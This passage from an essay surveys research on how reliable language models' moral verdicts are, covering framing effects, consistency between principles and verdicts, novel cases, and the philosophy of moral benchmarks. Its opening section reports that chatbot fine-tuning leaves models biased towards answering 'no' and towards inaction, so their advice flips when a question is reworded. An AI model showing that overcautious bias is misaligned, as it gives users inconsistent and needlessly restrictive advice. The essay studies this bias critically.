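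A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" gives opposite advice about the same situation. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

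The two biases are different kinds of evidence. One produces opposite verdicts on the same case, which cannot both be true, as with the order of the trolley stories. The other, the preference for inaction, is excessive only by comparison with people's answers, and people may be too willing to act. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, some of the models' caution might be justified. That defence is limited, since Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

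In the final study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, which another team had trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. All three versions started from a similar base and faced the same dilemmas, but their later training differed. The comparison is close to a direct test of whether verdicts change when the human input changes and the moral facts do not.

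In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 morally irrelevant short stories and pictures. Some were pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. The researchers placed the stories before moral questions that they gave to four models. One set of questions included 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Even in these easy cases, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule by over 30 percentage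 points. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, so the extra text itself may have disrupted this small model's answers.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models, did better. The stories had no statistically significant effect on its verdicts about other people's everyday conduct in either of the two data sets used to test this. So the result for Llama is a poor guide to how much irrelevant text changes the verdicts of larger models.

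It can be hard to say which wording is irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses personal dilemmas rewritten so that the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, or says that friends agree. These sentences don't change what happened, but a judge who knows little about the events might reasonably treat the friends' opinion as weak evidence, so a small shift in the verdict need not be a mistake.

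### Verdicts that should change with the case

A model that gives the same verdict however someone phrases the question might still miss a difference that matters. Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 short descriptions of people's conduct, taken from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. They made small edits that changed what each description meant, sometimes altering a single letter, and collected new ratings. Negative ratings mean the conduct was wrong.

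| Change to the description | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
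| Breaking → taking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

In the first three rows, people's judgments changed but the model's hardly did. In the last row, the model's judgments changed slightly more than people's. Agreement on the original descriptions was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would respond to a change in the case, just as the guard's 999 correct approvals out of a thousand were a poor guide to whether the guard would notice poison.

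These ratings do not show whether the model's error was moral or factual. A model that reads "shave" as a misprint for "shame" has misunderstood the facts, and might judge correctly if it understood them. Researchers could check this by asking the model to describe what happened before rating it. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models confuse opposites such as "good" and "bad" less often.

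Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a larger test with 22 models and 302 dilemmas. Each dilemma offers a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. For example, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the person choosing, such as family. They asked each question 60 times, in several formats and orders, and measured

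shift = Pr(model breaks the rule | varied case) − Pr(model breaks the rule | original case).

Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The models that most often kept the rule in the original cases shifted about as much as the others, so following the rule consistently in standard cases does not predict how a model responds to variations.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. Even when a model agreed with people on the original cases, its verdicts did not necessarily shift in response to the same changes. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's original preferences only 35% of the time, but its shifts after vivid descriptions correlated with theirs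 at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 50% of the original preferences, but its shifts for cases involving family members correlated with people's at only 0.09. These correlations are rough because there were so few dilemmas.

But it is unclear which shifts a reliable judge would make. Spelling out benefits that were already there does not change the case, so perhaps it should not change the verdict. Replacing strangers with family does change the case, but philosophers disagree about whether being someone's child makes it more permissible to kill on their behalf. To count a shift as correct, we need to know which features matter and how much, which is the content of a principle. Sauter and Schirmer can adjust a model's internal activity to make it more or less sensitive to these variations, but their method does not show which setting is right.

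### Stated principles compared with verdicts

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a study in which Nunes and colleagues gave models two questionnaires based on the same psychological theory. One asks how much people care about abstract values such as fairness and loyalty, and the other asks them to judge concrete violations. The models answered each questionnaire consistently, but their abstract answers conflicted with their concrete ones. Their verdicts about the violations could still have been reliable if the abstract answers played no part in producing them.

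Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) could apply a moral outlook consistently. For each scenario, they asked three versions of a question from the standpoint of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic with the help of another AI system and human annotators, then checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the outlook.

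This is good evidence that the models did not apply a single precise version of each outlook. It is weaker evidence about their verdicts, because two answers can reach the same verdict for contradictory reasons. The three versions of a question also raised slightly different moral tensions, so a careful judge might sometimes have answered them differently.

Inconsistency can also show up in choices between principles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents military decisions in which each option violates one of seven principles, and tests whether the model's choices are *transitive*. If a model puts avoiding injury ahead of fairness, and fairness ahead of loyalty, it should also put avoiding injury ahead of loyalty. Seven principles form 21 pairs, which gives about 2.1 million possible patterns of choice. Only 5,040 fit some strict ranking, so a model choosing at random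 would be unlikely to pass, but passing would not show that the model's ranking is correct. A model could also fail for a good reason. Ross, for instance, thinks that which duty is most pressing depends on the situation, so he would not expect one fixed ranking.

Some researchers compare a model's verdicts with its own conduct instead. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks both "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" about the same dilemma. *Principled Under Pressure* compares a model's judgement as an observer with what it does when it is the one acting. These are important tests of whether anyone should let a model act for them, but a model that acts against its verdicts may still be reliable about cases, just as an embezzler may know that embezzling is wrong.

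### Unfamiliar cases

A model may also do well on a standard dilemma because its training text included the dilemma and people's answers to it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They first gave 12 published cases to ordinary people and to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs, without an answer key. No model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks, which included identifying the morally relevant features and reaching a clear conclusion.

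The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. This time, three of the models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its estimated score implies that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The other three models and professional philosophers did about as well as ordinary people. No model did significantly worse than ordinary people at drawing a clear conclusion.

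This suggests that some models had more trouble noticing what mattered than reasoning about it. It does not show whether the trouble came from the cases being new or from the irrelevant details, because the researchers changed both. They also compared the models with the best human answer to each case, which is a higher standard than the average person's answer.

Zhu and Lazar, who tested newer models, are more optimistic. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' ordinary answers cover a modest share of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own lists, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers. Models' lists also included relevant points that the philosophers had missed. In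 a sample of cases chosen to favour the philosophers, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1.

An ordinary answer can therefore leave out considerations that a model is able to identify. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86% of the points with its lists and only 54% in its ordinary answers. If a small model does nearly as well as the best ones, listing considerations may not require much moral skill. A longer list is also more likely to include points from someone else's. Someone can mention both the client's trust and the manager's debts without giving them the right weight in the verdict.

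### What nobody has tested yet

Kierans and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, divide moral evaluation into two problems. The *value problem* is to predict what judgements a given population would make. The *norm problem* is to produce a verdict and a justification that validly derives it from a moral theory and the relevant features of the case. A model could solve either problem without solving the other. For example, it could predict that most people would refuse to push someone in front of a boxcar, yet be unable to work out what utilitarianism implies about the case.

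Kierans and colleagues reviewed nine representative benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They found three gaps:

- There is no shared, expert-checked record of what each moral theory implies about particular cases.
- Tests that examine a model's written reasoning often cannot tell whether it misunderstood a principle or misapplied it.
- There is no general way to test whether a model can find the relevant features of a new case for itself.

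A model may also reach its verdicts without using the reasons it gives for them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate moral competence in language models. In 33 of them, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the justifications produced the verdicts. Without such tests, we often cannot tell whether a false principle in a model's answer misled the model or was only added afterwards as an explanation.

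*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* sets a similar goal. It distinguishes moral *performance*, producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Such competence would help explain why a model's verdicts change correctly from case to case. But someone has to decide which considerations are relevant. Similarly, solving the norm problem perfectly for utilitarianism would show that a model can apply utilitarianism, but not that utilitarianism is true.

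### Agreement with people

Snoswell and colleagues found that 75% of the papers compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no such comparison can measure whether a system is ethical.

1. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system's answers with.
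2. The supposed answers in moral benchmarks record what people say. In the Moral Machine, for example, people on the internet chose whom a self-driving car should spare.
3. It does not follow from the fact that most people would spare the young that a car ought to do so.
4. So a high score shows agreement with those people, and not that the verdicts are correct.
5. Treating the answers as correct assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them, which philosophers dispute.

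They add that even if there are moral facts, the world contains endless rare situations that no benchmark includes. So a high score is no guarantee, but the same is true of tests of medical diagnosis, which are still useful. Step 4 is more important, but it doesn't quite show that benchmarks are useless to a realist, because if people are reliable about some cases, agreeing with them about those cases is evidence of being right.

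Suppose every case in a benchmark has a true yes-or-no verdict, and a model agrees with people on 95% of the cases. The model's share of correct verdicts can differ from people's by at most five percentage points, because the two can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. If people are right in 90% of cases, the model is right in 85% to 95%. If people are right in half, the model is right in 45% to 55%. The score therefore limits how far the model's reliability can be from ours on the cases included, but it doesn't show how reliable we are.

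Majority opinion can also be inconsistent when no individual is. Suppose three people agree that the manager's act was wrong if and only if the manager took the money secretly and secret taking is wrong. The first accepts both premises and condemns the act. The second accepts only that the manager took the money secretly, and the third accepts only that secret taking is wrong, so neither condemns it. Two of the three accept each premise, but only one condemns the act. If a model's answers always matched the majority's, they would include both premises and the verdict that the act was not wrong. Snoswell and colleagues mention such inconsistency as one reason to stop looking for a single correct answer to most moral questions, and to ask instead whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, well supported and consistent. But judging that a verdict is unreasonable also requires some moral view.

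For a realist, then, the tests neither strengthen nor weaken the reliability challenge. Training explains why models agree with people, but the realist still needs to explain why people agree with the moral facts. A model's agreement also gives people little extra reason to trust their own principles, because the model learned from people. A benchmark could even penalise a model for being right. If developers in a slave-owning society had trained a model on their neighbours' writings and tested it on their neighbours' verdicts, it would have lost marks for saying that returning a runaway slave was wrong.

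Anti-realists reach different conclusions depending on what they replace independent moral facts with. An error theorist thinks no act is wrong, so the model auditor's condemnation of the manager is false no matter how well the auditor responds to evidence of consent. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes rather than state facts. They can ask whether they share the attitudes a model's answers express, but most would not look for independent facts that those answers might match.

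A relativist who thinks that moral truth depends on a community's standards can welcome the dependence on human opinion that worries realists. If the community had held different standards, the moral truth and the model's verdicts would both have differed, so the model would still have been right. But this works only if the model learned from the right community. A system trained mostly on the judgements of American crowd workers may be wrong about what is right in Lagos or Seoul. It may even be wrong about the United States, if moral truth there depends on what people would think on reflection rather than on their quick answers to an online question. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend talking about "values" rather than "ethics", because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.
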